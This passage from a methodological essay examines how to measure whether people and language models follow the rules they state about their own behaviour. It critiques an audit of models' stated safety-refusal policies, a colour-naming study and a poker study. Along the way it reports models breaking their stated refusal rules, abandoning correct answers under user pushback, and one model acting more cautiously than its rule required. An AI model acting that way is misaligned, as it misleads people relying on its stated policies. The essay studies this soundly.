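All 14,072 violations in the audit came from SORRY-Bench, and none from XSTest or OR-Bench. Mittal takes this to confirm that the violations are genuine inconsistencies. But under the stated method, an absolute rule predicts refusal even of XSTest's harmless requests, so complying with one should count as a violation. Llama's stated rule was absolute refusal in 36 of the 45 categories, yet the model refused only 36 percent of XSTest requests, so it should have accumulated many violations there.

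The most likely explanation for the absence of violations on harmless requests is that those requests were never scored. In Mittal's worked example, GPT-4.1's rule about threats and intimidation has 207 scored items, supposedly including some from XSTest. The ten original requests and their 200 altered versions would already account for all of these. If the harmless requests were not scored, the absence of violations on them is not evidence about the models' consistency.

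The scoring left out harmless requests, which is defensible because a policy of refusing to help with threats needn't cover a harmless question that only sounds threatening. As a result, every scored prediction was "refuse", and each score is the share of harmful requests that the model refused. A model that refused everything would score 1.0 whatever policy it stated, which a comparison with a suitable baseline would reveal. o4-mini refused all of the OR-Bench requests, which sound toxic but are harmless. Some of those refusals may have contradicted its conditional rules, but they did not affect its score.

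The type of rule also seems to have determined how difficult the scored requests were. About 6 percent of GPT-4.1's 1,879 violations, or 113, involved its 32 adaptive rules, which had an average violation rate of 36.4 percent. At that rate, scoring these rules on the ten original requests each would give about 116 violations, while scoring them on all 210 requests each would give about 2,450, more than GPT-4.1's total for all rules. So Mittal apparently scored adaptive rules only on the original requests, probably because it is unclear what a policy that depends on framing predicts for a rewritten request. But GPT-4.1 refused 67 percent of the original requests and only 23 percent of the altered ones, so its least definite rules were apparently not tested on the hardest requests.

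Underspecified rules raise GPT-4.1's score considerably. With ten original requests and 200 altered ones in each category, GPT-4.1 refused about 25 percent of all harmful requests and Llama about 21 percent. If every rule had been applied to every request, their scores would have been about 0.25 and 0.21, and most of GPT-4.1's lead of 0.545 to 0.245 would have disappeared. By the same calculation, o4-mini would have scored about 0.76, so its lead is probably not a result of vagueness. The opacity penalty does not capture this effect because it counts only policies that the judge could not classify. GPT-4.1 had none, yet its rules covered only about a third of the harmful requests, compared with about two thirds for o4-mini.

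Some of the audit's predictions have the opposite problem, because they rely on rules that may not apply. All four models stated an absolute rule for the category "Dangerous advice: animal poisoning", and their scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. The requests counted as violations included listing ten endangered fishes and how to catch them, and instructions for hunting tigers, neither of which involves poison. Mittal checked by hand that requests matched their category labels in the five lowest-scoring categories, but a coder who read this label literally would have marked both requests as undetermined. Counting them as violations instead raises coverage and lowers measured faithfulness.

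### Comparing people with models

Vagueness alone can produce a difference in measured faithfulness between people and models. Suppose every person and model gives the same thirteen answers about the drawings. Sixty percent of the people describe their rule as "a good amount" and the rest say "most", while only 10 percent of the models say "a good amount". With undetermined items excluded, measured faithfulness averages 91 percent for the people and 79 percent for the models.

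Differences in how rules are worded can be large enough to affect results. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, a study of grid puzzles, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) could not classify 18.8 percent of the rules people gave for puzzles they solved correctly. Excluding those rules raises the share of human rules that captured the intended idea from 74.0 to 91.1 percent, compared with 72.7 percent for OpenAI's o3.

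A researcher can guard against this by reporting coverage, bounds and the score on *shared items* (those for which both speakers' rules determine an answer) next to each faithfulness rate. The table reports these figures for a person whose stated rule is "when a good amount of it is red" and a model whose stated rule is "only when more than half of it is red". The person and the model again give identical answers.

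| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 54% | 100% |
| Faithfulness rate, undetermined items excluded | 100% | 77% |
| Bounds | 54–100% | 77% |
| Faithfulness rate on the seven shared items | 100% | 100% |

On the excluded-items score, the person appears to score 23 points higher than the model, but the bounds show that the person could equally have scored below the model with a fuller rule. A ranking is safe only when one speaker's lower bound is above the other's upper bound, and here the model's score falls inside the person's range. The person and the model score the same on the shared items.

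Scoring speakers only on shared items can hide differences in faithfulness, because the vaguer rule determines which items remain, and those are mostly the easy ones. Suppose a second model states the same rule as the first but follows it exactly, answering "white" at 30, 40 and 50 percent. It would be more faithful than the first, yet both would score 100 percent on the seven items they share with the person. The researcher can still compare the two models with each other on all thirteen items. With many speakers, it makes sense to find the shared items separately for each pair. Otherwise, one very vague rule could remove most of the items from every comparison.

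## Vacuous and overly general rules

One of the three replies in the invented example, "When it looks red to me," still has no score. The participant has answered the question, probably truthfully, but a coder who hasn't seen the thirteen answers can't tell what the reply predicts for most of the drawings. Once the coder has seen them, the reply can be made to fit perfectly by assuming that every drawing the participant called red looked red to them. The faithfulness rate is therefore either undefined or 100 percent, depending only on whether the coder has seen the answers.

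### Rules that predict nothing, forbid nothing or add nothing

Suppose another participant says, "I call a fire engine red even when it's muddy." This rule predicts nothing about the thirteen drawings, so its coverage is zero and its faithfulness rate can't be calculated. A researcher could easily test it by adding a picture of a muddy fire engine.

A *vacuous rule* is one that no response could violate. In the notation for coded rules, c(x) is the whole set of responses R for every possible item, not only for those in the experiment. "When it looks red to me" is vacuous because the only evidence of how a drawing looks to the participant is the answer itself, so using different items doesn't help. Some rules that seem vacuous are not. "I usually refuse" doesn't determine the response to any single refund request, but a clerk who refused only two requests in 20 would have violated it. "Unless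 there's a good reason" also has content if people can agree on what counts as a good reason.

An *overly general rule* makes predictions but adds little to what an observer already knew. "I call it red when all of it is red and white when none of it is" correctly predicts two of the thirteen answers, but anyone could have predicted those two without the rule. "I always say red" predicts all thirteen and is wrong about four. An observer who knew only that "red" was the more common answer could have done equally well by guessing "red" every time.

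A coder can usually recognise a vacuous rule from its text and should label it vacuous instead of giving it a faithfulness rate. To recognise an overly general rule, the coder also has to know what an observer would have predicted without it. Mittal's opacity penalty, for instance, lowers a speaker's score for policies that are too vague to test, but not for policies that anyone could have guessed.

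### The demand that a rule be refutable

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific claim must be refutable in principle. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies this standard to claims about the inner workings of AI models, and cites a warning by Leavitt and Morcos against explanations that merely redescribe behaviour. For example, a participant could say, "I said white to the first four drawings and red to the other nine." This matches all thirteen answers but predicts nothing about a fourteenth drawing, so it is safer to test a rule on items the speaker has not yet answered.

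In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim similarly required the statements in an explanation to have empirical content and be testable. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, apply this condition to a method that describes a language model's internal states in English. One copy of the model turns a state into a description, and another tries to reconstruct the state from that description. A description counts as good if the reconstruction is accurate.

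Šekrst and Geld imagine a description of a model's state with two clauses. The first is that the state becomes active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first clause is enough to identify the state, the second could be false without making the reconstruction much worse. An accurate reconstruction would then be no evidence that the model is softening anything. To find out, a researcher would have to alter the state and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the second clause predicts. Šekrst and Geld suggest giving such a clause credit in proportion to its predictions that prove correct.

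Stated rules can contain untested clauses. Suppose a participant says, "I call it red when more than a quarter of it is red, because I go by the overall impression," and the threshold correctly predicts all thirteen of the participant's answers. Deleting the remark about the overall impression changes no prediction, so the perfect score doesn't support that remark. A coder can check any clause by deleting it and coding the rule again.

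The fewer patterns of answers a rule allows, the more refutable it is, and in a small experiment these patterns can be counted. Refutability separates vacuous rules from the rest, but it doesn't identify overly general ones. Thirteen answers with two options each can form 2¹³, or 8,192, patterns. "When it looks red to me" allows all of them, so no set of answers could refute it. "When a good amount of it is red" allows 2⁶, or 64, if it is coded as leaving six drawings undetermined. "Only when more than half of it is red" allows just one, so any other pattern would refute it. "I always say red" also allows just one, which makes it as refutable as a rule about these drawings can be, but it adds nothing beyond the fact that "red" is the more common answer.

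### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?*, from 2023, introduced two measures of how well an explanation helps people predict a model's other answers. In one of its tasks, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions and explained their answers. Language models then wrote related questions, and human annotators judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the answer to "Can pigs use chopsticks?" is yes, since pigs are omnivores, but "Omnivores can eat meat" doesn't imply an answer. The researchers called questions with no implied answer "unsimulatable" and excluded them.

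*Precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the answer that its explanation implied. It is the faithfulness rate under another name. *Generality* measures how varied those questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of simulatable questions

"Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it has implications for a wider variety of questions. Precision averaged about 80 percent on the yes-or-no questions. In one failure, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, then denied that pork belly would be hard to find. Precision was almost uncorrelated with generality and with how convincing people found the explanations, so neither could be used to estimate it.

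An uninformative rule can still score well on these measures. A vacuous explanation has no simulatable questions, so it is left out of the average and doesn't lower it. Generality depends on how different the covered items are, not on how many there are. For example, if the similarity of two drawings is 1 minus the difference in their share of red, a rule that covers all thirteen drawings has a generality of 0.39. The rule about completely red and completely white drawings covers only two, but its generality is 1 because they are as different as possible. Its precision is also 1, although it predicts only what everyone expected.

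Limpijankit and colleagues applied both measures to open-ended tasks, where the prediction is a set of acceptable outputs. They told the models to explain news summaries in abstract terms and threatened a heavy penalty for being too specific. These explanations had a generality of about 0.5 and applied to 74 of 76 new articles. For medical advice, generality was 0.20 to 0.26, and only 52 of 90 new questions were simulatable.

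An explanation that a summary "should include the key event" rules out most possible texts, but readers already expect this of a news summary and could have made the same prediction without the explanation. Much of the high precision for news may therefore come from readers' existing expectations. The study did not compare these scores with predictions by people who had not read the explanation.

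### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues do make that comparison, since their observers predict a model's answers both without its explanation and with it. Their measure, the *normalized simulatability gain*, is the share of an observer's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means that the explanation removes every error, and 0 means that it makes no difference. A negative gain means that the observer does worse with the explanation. Dividing by the errors made without the explanation adjusts for observers who already predict well and so have less room to improve.

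An observer who always guesses "red" gets nine of the thirteen drawings right. Given a stated rule, the observer follows it wherever it makes a prediction and otherwise keeps guessing "red". The rule "I always say red" leaves the score at nine, a gain of 0. "Only when more than half of it is red" raises the score to ten, a gain of (10 − 9) ÷ (13 − 9), or 0.25. "When a third or more of it is red" raises it to twelve, a gain of 0.75, with the only error on the drawing that is 30 percent red.

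The last column of the table uses a different observer, who assumes that people call an object red when more than half of it is red. This observer gets ten answers right without any help from the participant.

| Stated rule | Coverage | Faithfulness rate | Gain for observer who guesses "red" | Gain for observer who assumes "more than half" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When it looks red to me" | 0% | None | 0 | 0 |
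| "Red when all of it is, white when none of it is" | 15% | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |
| "I always say red" | 100% | 69% | 0 | −0.33 |
| "When a good amount of it is red" | 54% | 100% | 0.75 | 0 |
| "Only when more than half of it is red" | 100% | 77% | 0.25 | 0 |
| "When a third or more of it is red" | 100% | 92% | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Only "a third or more" helps both observers, because they learn something from it about this participant that they would not have assumed about people in general.

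Every scored prediction in Mittal's audit of safety policies was "refuse". For all four models, including the top-scoring o4-mini, an observer who read the policies would therefore have done exactly as well as one who always guessed "refuse".

Mayne and colleagues drew their questions from seven datasets. Examples include whether a patient has heart disease and whether an employee is likely to leave. They paired each question with a similar one from the same dataset, which gave 7,000 pairs. Outside the moral dilemmas, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. The observers saw the first question and the model's answer to it, then predicted the model's answer to the second.

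The observers were right 64 to 75 percent of the time without explanations, depending on the model they were predicting, and 70 to 82 percent of the time with explanations. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, a gain of 0.35, near the top of the study's range of 0.11 to 0.37. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) later applied the measure to models' written reasoning and found gains of 0.23 to 0.33 for several versions of two Qwen3 models.

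Averages can hide harmful explanations. The average gain was 0.43 on the diabetes dataset but only 0.06 on moral dilemmas, where Google's Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −0.30. Some explanations misled all five observers. This was more likely when the two questions about a person's income differed in education, but differences in race, sex or age had no such effect, so the main cause was not that the models hid the influence of sensitive characteristics. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant features.

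A rule can have a high gain and still be a bad one to follow. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a poor safety policy, but an accurate description of it lets an observer predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will accept. After Pres and colleagues trained a model to state rules that better matched its behaviour, another model's success at predicting the first model's refusals rose from 36 to 92 percent.

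### Comparison with a generic description

An explanation can help an observer without containing anything specific to the speaker. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced gains only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 percent with the model's own explanation and 31.7 percent with another model's. Across the five families, the substitutes kept 88 to 95 percent of the original gain.

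One reason may be that explanations correct a general mistake by observers. Without an explanation, observers predicted a change of answer in 17 to 39 percent of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. With one, they did so in 12 to 20 percent. A plausible account of why the first answer was right might have this effect whoever wrote it.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested more directly whether models' self-descriptions are specific to the model giving them. They used nine behavioural evaluations and 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees, with a separate rate for each academic subject. The models predicted their own rates and also answered the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation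 between the predictions and the target model's measured rates.

| What the predicting model saw | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general | Average of other models' predictions about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the items helped models predict their own behaviour, but being asked about themselves did not. A model's item-based answers correlated only slightly more with its own behaviour (0.27) than with other models' behaviour (0.25). Asking models about themselves mainly introduced a bias. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

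This would be unsurprising if all models behaved alike, since a generic description would then be as good as a model-specific one. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to each model. The share ranged from about 4 percent on a capability evaluation to about 97 percent on evaluations of whether agents follow policies. Self-knowledge could have helped on the policy evaluations, but the models received only the opening of those long interactions, which may have made their behaviour hard to forecast even with good self-knowledge.

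Blandfort and Pawar asked the models for numbers, not rules in their own words, and acknowledge that a single number may leave out conditions that a speaker could have described. Their study therefore doesn't show that free-text rules are equally generic, but it does show why a rule that matches its speaker's behaviour is weak evidence of self-knowledge until someone has tried a generic rule on the same behaviour.

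A researcher can score each speaker's responses against other speakers' rules, whether the speakers are people or models. Suppose most people give the rule "more than half". If a participant gives the same rule and it matches their responses to 10 of the 13 drawings, a typical stranger's rule will match the same 10. For a participant who says "a third or more", their own rule might match two more drawings than the typical rule does. This comparison is also relevant to Nisbett and Wilson's suggestion that people explain themselves with general theories about what causes a judgement. If they are right, a participant's own rule should usually predict their responses no better than a description of how people in general decide.

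The borrowed rule should be as similar as possible to the speaker's own, apart from whose behaviour it describes. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, shows how much the choice of control can matter in experiments on models' internal states. A hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer. Altering what seemed to be the internal trace of that hint had a large effect when the model explained itself, clearly larger than the effect of a random alteration with similar geometry. But an alteration derived by the same procedure from scrambled data reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. Likewise, a speaker's numerical threshold should be compared with someone else's numerical threshold, not with a vague remark.

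In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of why a planned change to a machine-learning experiment should work by comparing them with explanations borrowed from other runs. In 72 cases involving predictions about molecules, a language model forecast each result twice. Its two forecasts were 64.5 percent closer together with the matching explanation than with none, and 59.1 percent closer with a borrowed one. The average error barely changed, at 0.0206 without an explanation, 0.0204 with the matching one and 0.0202 with the borrowed one. The borrowed explanations were a demanding comparison because they concerned the same change to the same task, but even the matching ones hardly reduced the error compared with having none. Explanations can evidently make predictions more consistent without making them more accurate.

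### Objections to the gain

The gain depends on the observer and the items. The observer who always guesses "red" gains 0.75 from "a good amount", while the observer who assumes "more than half" gains nothing. Results from real studies also conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations with five observers, from Gemma 3 12B to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and found that explanations from ordinary models gave no benefit. After training, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific predictions were often wrong. The paper suggests that its tasks may explain why its results differ from the positive results of Mayne and colleagues.

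Observers may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as observers to predict the output of text classifiers. The classifiers were right on half of the test items, so an observer who always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Observers who saw only the task and the category names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and explanations added little. When the researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1", the best explanation only revealed which category each label stood for and contained no information about how the classifier worked.

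These results are a reason to treat a gain as a comparison that depends on the stated conditions as well as the rule. Speakers' gains can still be compared if every speaker faces the same items and observers. The five observers used by Mayne and colleagues ranked the 18 models in broadly similar orders, with a coefficient of agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Poché and colleagues recommend using several observers and including extra items that the classifier gets wrong, since those show what is distinctive about it. For the drawings, this means including many that are between 20 and 60 percent red. It also helps to give the observer a rule that the researcher knows to be informative. Ning and colleagues did this with an explanation they had written themselves, and the forecasts improved. If such a rule doesn't improve an observer's forecasts, a zero gain with that observer is only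 weak evidence that another rule is uninformative.

An observer who already predicts well without the rule has little room to improve. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash by 4.8 percentage points, from 79.4 percent, and that of Qwen3-32B by 11.9 points, from 65.0 percent. Normalizing by the largest possible improvement narrows the difference but doesn't remove it, with gains of about 0.23 and 0.34. Some difference is appropriate, because a rule that an observer could have guessed is uninformative to that observer. It becomes a problem when the researcher compares people with models. A language model may be better at guessing what other models do than what people do, which would make the models' rules look less informative. Reporting accuracy without the rule for each group would reveal this. The researcher can also add a simple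 observer who always guesses the most common response, which gives a comparison that doesn't depend on knowledge of either group. If that observer is already right every time, the gain is undefined and the researcher needs more varied items.

The most serious objection to the gain is that it penalises honesty. If a participant decides by how red a drawing looks, with no threshold in mind, "When it looks red to me" is a truthful answer but has a gain of 0. Inconsistent behaviour also limits the gain any rule can achieve. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach a gain of only 0.78, because the model sometimes answers the same question differently. The model's measured gain was 0.36.

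The objection is weaker for rules that are only partly vague. "A good amount" gains 0.75 for the observer who guesses "red", three times as much as the precise but less accurate "more than half". A speaker who invents a boundary to sound informative risks misleading the observer. For a completely vague rule, though, the objection is right if a researcher treats the gain as a measure of faithfulness. A low gain shows that the rule didn't help an observer, but the rule may still be true.

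It therefore makes sense to report faithfulness and informativeness separately, alongside coverage. "A third or more" would have a faithfulness rate of 92 percent and a gain of 0.75 for the observer who guesses "red", while "I always say red" would have 69 percent and 0. "When it looks red to me" would have no faithfulness rate and a gain of 0. A single combined score would not distinguish a speaker who broke a clear rule from one who never stated a testable rule.

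## Telling a violation from an error in applying the rule

The participant who said "when most of it is red" also called drawings red when they were only 30, 40 and 50 percent red. On the charitable reading, those are three violations in thirteen. But the participant may have mistaken the drawing that was 40 percent red for one that was more than half red, and then followed the rule. That would be an *application error*, in which the speaker misperceives the item or misapplies the rule while trying to follow it.

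### Where a mismatch can arise

The table shows five ways the answer "red" could appear in the data for a drawing that is 40 percent red when the coded rule predicts "white".

| Where it arises | What happens | Type of mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the item | The participant thinks that 55 percent of the drawing is red | Application error |
| Applying the rule | The participant judges the amount correctly but compares it with the wrong cut-off | Application error |
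| Giving the response | The participant decides on "white" but presses the wrong button | Slip, best grouped with application errors |
| Recording the rule or response | The researcher misreads what the participant said | Research error |
| Deciding in another way | The participant knows the rule and the amount, but says "red" because apples are red | Genuine violation |

All five look the same in the data, and each lowers the faithfulness rate. Everyone would want to remove the researcher's own mistakes, but whether to excuse application errors is disputed because a stated rule can be understood in two ways. If it describes what the speaker is trying to do, an error in carrying it out doesn't make it false, just as a waiter who gets the total of a bill wrong was still adding it up. If it tells other people what to expect, any departure from it misleads them, whatever the cause.

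Two recent studies handled errors in applying a rule in opposite ways. Nemitz and colleagues excused people's mismatches in naming colours as errors of perception, while a study of poker-playing models treated misapplied rules as the main failure it found. Either approach can be reasonable, but a comparison of people with models needs to use the same one for both.

### Naming the colour of partly coloured drawings

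Nemitz and colleagues collected black-and-white outline drawings of 220 objects and generated 25 outlines of simple shapes. A program coloured each drawing in small square patches until the colour covered the required share, which was one of the thirteen levels used in the invented example. Some objects had their usual colour and others had an unusual one, such as blue for a strawberry, while the shapes had no usual colour.

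The human results come from 173 people, after the researchers excluded ten who failed checks on their attention or their answers. Each person saw 90 drawings and chose between white, the added colour and a colour that did not appear. They also used a slider to set the percentage of an object's pixels that had to be coloured for it to count as that colour. Some did this before seeing the drawings and others afterwards.

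| When people stated their threshold | Average stated threshold | Threshold observed in their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drawings | 60% | 33% |
| After the drawings | 52% | 26% |

When the researchers scored people against the observed thresholds instead of the stated ones, faithfulness on half-coloured drawings rose from about 30 percent to over 80 percent.

The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Each person gave one threshold for 90 drawings, but the models gave a new one for every image. The researchers varied whether a model stated its rule before or after naming the colour, and whether it could see the image while stating the rule. When a model could see the image, its threshold tended to rise with the amount of colour. Qwen's average threshold for familiar objects in their usual colours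 rose from 30 percent for drawings with no colour to over 60 percent for fully coloured ones. Thresholds that the models stated before seeing an image did not rise this way.

Nemitz and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini broke its own rules in nearly 60 percent of cases on familiar objects. When asked to estimate how much of each object was coloured, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.6 came close to the true figures, while Haiku 4.5 and Qwen tended to overestimate. The researchers concluded that misperception, which they used to explain people's mismatches, could not fully explain the models' mismatches.

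### Do people follow their rules when models do not?

Only the people's answers were scored against a refitted threshold. Refitting measures consistency, so anyone who answers consistently would score well even if they broke their stated rule. If someone states a threshold of 60 percent but always switches to the colour's name at 10 percent, the refitted threshold is 10 percent and their score is perfect. Someone who lied about their threshold would score just as well, as would a model that named colours consistently if its threshold were also refitted.

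Only the models took the estimation test. For people's estimates, Nemitz and colleagues relied on earlier research, mainly a 2004 study by Chan and Wang, which they cite as showing that people overestimate coverage by 10 to 20 percent even in simple displays. They also cite *Overestimation of variability in ensembles of color value and size* (Warden, Witt and colleagues, 2025), but that study concerns how varied people think a set of colours or sizes is, not how much of an object a colour covers.

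A closer comparison is *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT*, in which 40 radiologists estimated what percentage of a lung was marked in red on artificial scans. They were off by about 1 percentage point on simple images but overestimated by about 10 points on images designed to be harder to judge. Radiologists have more practice at this than most people, so the participants in the colour study may have made larger errors.

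How many mismatches misperception can explain depends on the size of the bias. A person with the average figures states a threshold of 60 percent but starts using the colour's name at 33 percent, and so violates the stated rule at three of the thirteen levels (40, 50 and 55 percent). If the person overestimates by 20 points, those drawings look 60, 70 and 75 percent coloured, and the rule predicts all three answers. With a bias of 10 points, the mismatch at 40 percent remains, and with a bias of 1 point, all three remain. The study did not measure the bias in the people whose mismatches it was meant to explain, so misperception could account for all of those mismatches or almost none.

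The slider question may have caused part of the gap. It asked what percentage of pixels "should" be coloured, and then at what point participants would personally say that an object was that colour. Someone could easily answer with the standard they thought proper instead of the one they used, in which case the researchers recorded a different rule from the one they wanted.

There is some evidence that people were trying to follow their rules. Those who stated a threshold before naming the drawings' colours used the colour's name less often for drawings that were 5 to 50 percent coloured. Stating a rule may have made them try to keep to it, although the question might simply have drawn their attention to the amount of colour.

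The evidence of violations is stronger for GPT-5-mini, Haiku 4.5 and Qwen, which named a colour for 15 to 25 percent of familiar objects that had no colour. People never did this. When an object was 10 percent coloured, these models used the colour's name most of the time, while about 80 percent of people's answers were "white". Overestimating coverage by 10 or 20 points cannot raise 10 percent above half. GPT-5-mini also estimated coverage accurately when tested, so many of its mismatches are probably genuine violations.

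Even so, the contrast between people and models is less clear than the paper suggests. The figure of nearly 60 percent for GPT-5-mini seems to describe the levels where it did worst, since elsewhere the paper reports that its faithfulness drops "as low as 40%". The corresponding figure for people is about 70 percent, at half coverage. The paper also reports that, for familiar objects in their usual colours, each model's use of colour names departed from its rule by an average of 25 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, 21 for GPT-5 and 9 for Opus 4.6. The average person described above would violate the rule at 3 of 13 levels, or 23 percent. This puts people near GPT-5 and well behind Opus, though the comparison is rough because a person built from averages may resemble nobody in the study.

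Opus may owe some of its advantage to choosing a new threshold for each image. Its answers about an apple that was 10 percent red show why a researcher should look at estimates and responses together. In one conversation, Opus estimated that the apple was 15 to 25 percent red, set a threshold of 30 percent, and called it red. Misperception doesn't explain that answer, which breaks the rule even if Opus's estimate is accepted. In another conversation, Opus set a threshold of 65 percent, estimated that the apple was 30 to 40 percent red, and called it white. That answer followed the rule, even though the estimate was badly wrong.

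The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title, *Humans Follow Introspective Rules, VLMs Don't*. (VLMs, or vision-language models, are language models that accept images.) At least one model broke its rules for reasons other than misjudging colour. People may have been following theirs, but finding out would require asking them how much of each drawing was coloured.

### Poker players that reason one way and act another

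In the colour study, the researchers could read each answer directly. When an answer is buried in prose, researchers can introduce mismatches themselves when extracting it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker and compared the decision stated in each model's reasoning with the action it took. One program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call". Another read a line where the model had to write its decision in a fixed form.

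| Model | Mismatch using phrases | Decisions the program could read | Mismatch using the fixed line | Decisions the program could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 33.3% | 44% | 0.0% | 98% |

The phrase-searching program did badly because players consider several actions before choosing one. A model might write, "I could call here, but raising is stronger." The program took the last phrase it recognised, which was often an option the model had rejected. DeepSeek wrote the longest reasoning and had the highest false mismatch rate.

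The fixed line is a strong reason to ask speakers to state their conclusion separately. But the model wrote that line just before giving its action, so a match between the two shows only that it carried out a decision it had already written down, not that the decision followed from the reasoning.

Wang tested that step in another 50 hands with Haiku 4.5. Before each action, the model had to write its *equity* (roughly its chance of winning the hand), the *pot odds* (the chance of winning needed to make a call worthwhile), the rule for choosing an action, and its decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. Wang checked the equity figures against computer simulations.

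The model took the action the rule required in 60.6 percent of 791 decisions. Its equity estimate was within 0.15 of the simulated value in 68 percent of decisions. Among the wrong decisions that Wang could interpret, 65 percent came from misapplying a correctly stated rule to reasonable estimates, 19 percent came from a bad equity estimate, and 16 percent were close to a cut-off.

In one hand, Haiku 4.5 put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.25. It correctly calculated the cut-off for raising as 0.30, but then described 0.42 as "not significantly above" that figure and called. In 97 percent of the misapplications, as in this one, the rule required a raise and the model did something more cautious. On average, its equity was 0.22 above the cut-off, so few of these were close decisions.

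If the model had just been bad at comparing numbers, it should have erred in both directions. It erred in only one, which suggests that caution overrode the rule. That would make these mismatches violations, although Wang calls them misapplications. A one-sided pattern is not enough by itself, because people who overestimate colour also err in one direction. The evidence is stronger here because the model had written down its estimates, and its action contradicted the rule even by those estimates.

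This is also not clearly a failure of self-description. Wang says that the model "restates" the rule, so the rule apparently came from the instructions and not from the model's own account of how it plays. The rule is also crude poker advice, because a cautious player has good reasons not to raise every time equity slightly exceeds what the pot odds require. Haiku 4.5 may have been following a policy it would have described differently if asked.

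### Controls that help to identify the cause

Repeating items shows how often a speaker slips at random. Suppose a participant chooses between two responses and gives the unintended one with probability e each time. Two answers to the same item will then differ with probability:

d = 2e(1 − e)

If e is 0.08, about 15 percent of repeated items will get different answers. A researcher who observes d can work backwards to e:

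e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) ÷ 2

Repetition can't identify a steady bias, because someone who sees 40 percent as 60 percent will probably do so again. People may also remember their earlier answer, which makes them look more consistent.

A researcher can detect consistent errors of perception by asking the speaker to estimate whatever the rule depends on, such as the share of red. Let x be the item, x̂ the item as the speaker perceived it, and b(x) the response. If b(x) differs from the coded prediction c(x) but equals c(x̂), misperception explains the mismatch. If b(x) also differs from c(x̂), as with the apple that Opus called red, something else must have caused the mismatch. Collecting the estimates in a separate session is safer, because a speaker who has just said "red" may adjust the estimate to justify the answer. However, a separate question may produce an estimate that played no part in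 the original answer, since GPT-5-mini can estimate coverage when asked but may not do so before naming a colour.

Another control is to give participants their own stated rule as an instruction. The researcher tells the participant, "Say 'red' only when more than half of the drawing is red," and shows the drawings again. If the participant now says "white" for a drawing that is 40 percent red, they could apply the rule all along, and their earlier answer of "red" was probably a violation. If they still say "red", they may be misjudging how much of the drawing is red. The instruction should come last, since it reveals what the researcher is testing.

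The instruction must also match the rule used for scoring. Wang gave some poker players a rule in their instructions and found that it didn't help. Their actions matched the reference action 49 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 53 to 61 percent for players with other instructions. But the instructions told them to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, while the scoring required a raise if equity exceeded the pot odds by at least 0.05. A player who called with equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.25 followed the instruction, but the call was scored as wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence that models can't follow a rule they have been given.

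The researcher can also have other people apply the rule, as with the yoked participants who worked from another person's instructions. The colour study could easily have added this check. If several people told to use "more than half" also say "red" at 40 percent, the drawings are probably hard to judge. If they apply the rule correctly, the drawings are not hard to judge in general, although the original speaker may still be unusually bad at judging them.

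A program can apply the stated rule in place of a second person when the items are numbers or symbols. It makes no errors of attention, so any mismatch with the speaker's answers must come from the speaker or from the translation of the rule into code. This matters for tasks like the grid puzzles Beger and colleagues studied, where some people and models stated a correct rule but gave a wrong answer.

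### How often people and models misapply a known rule

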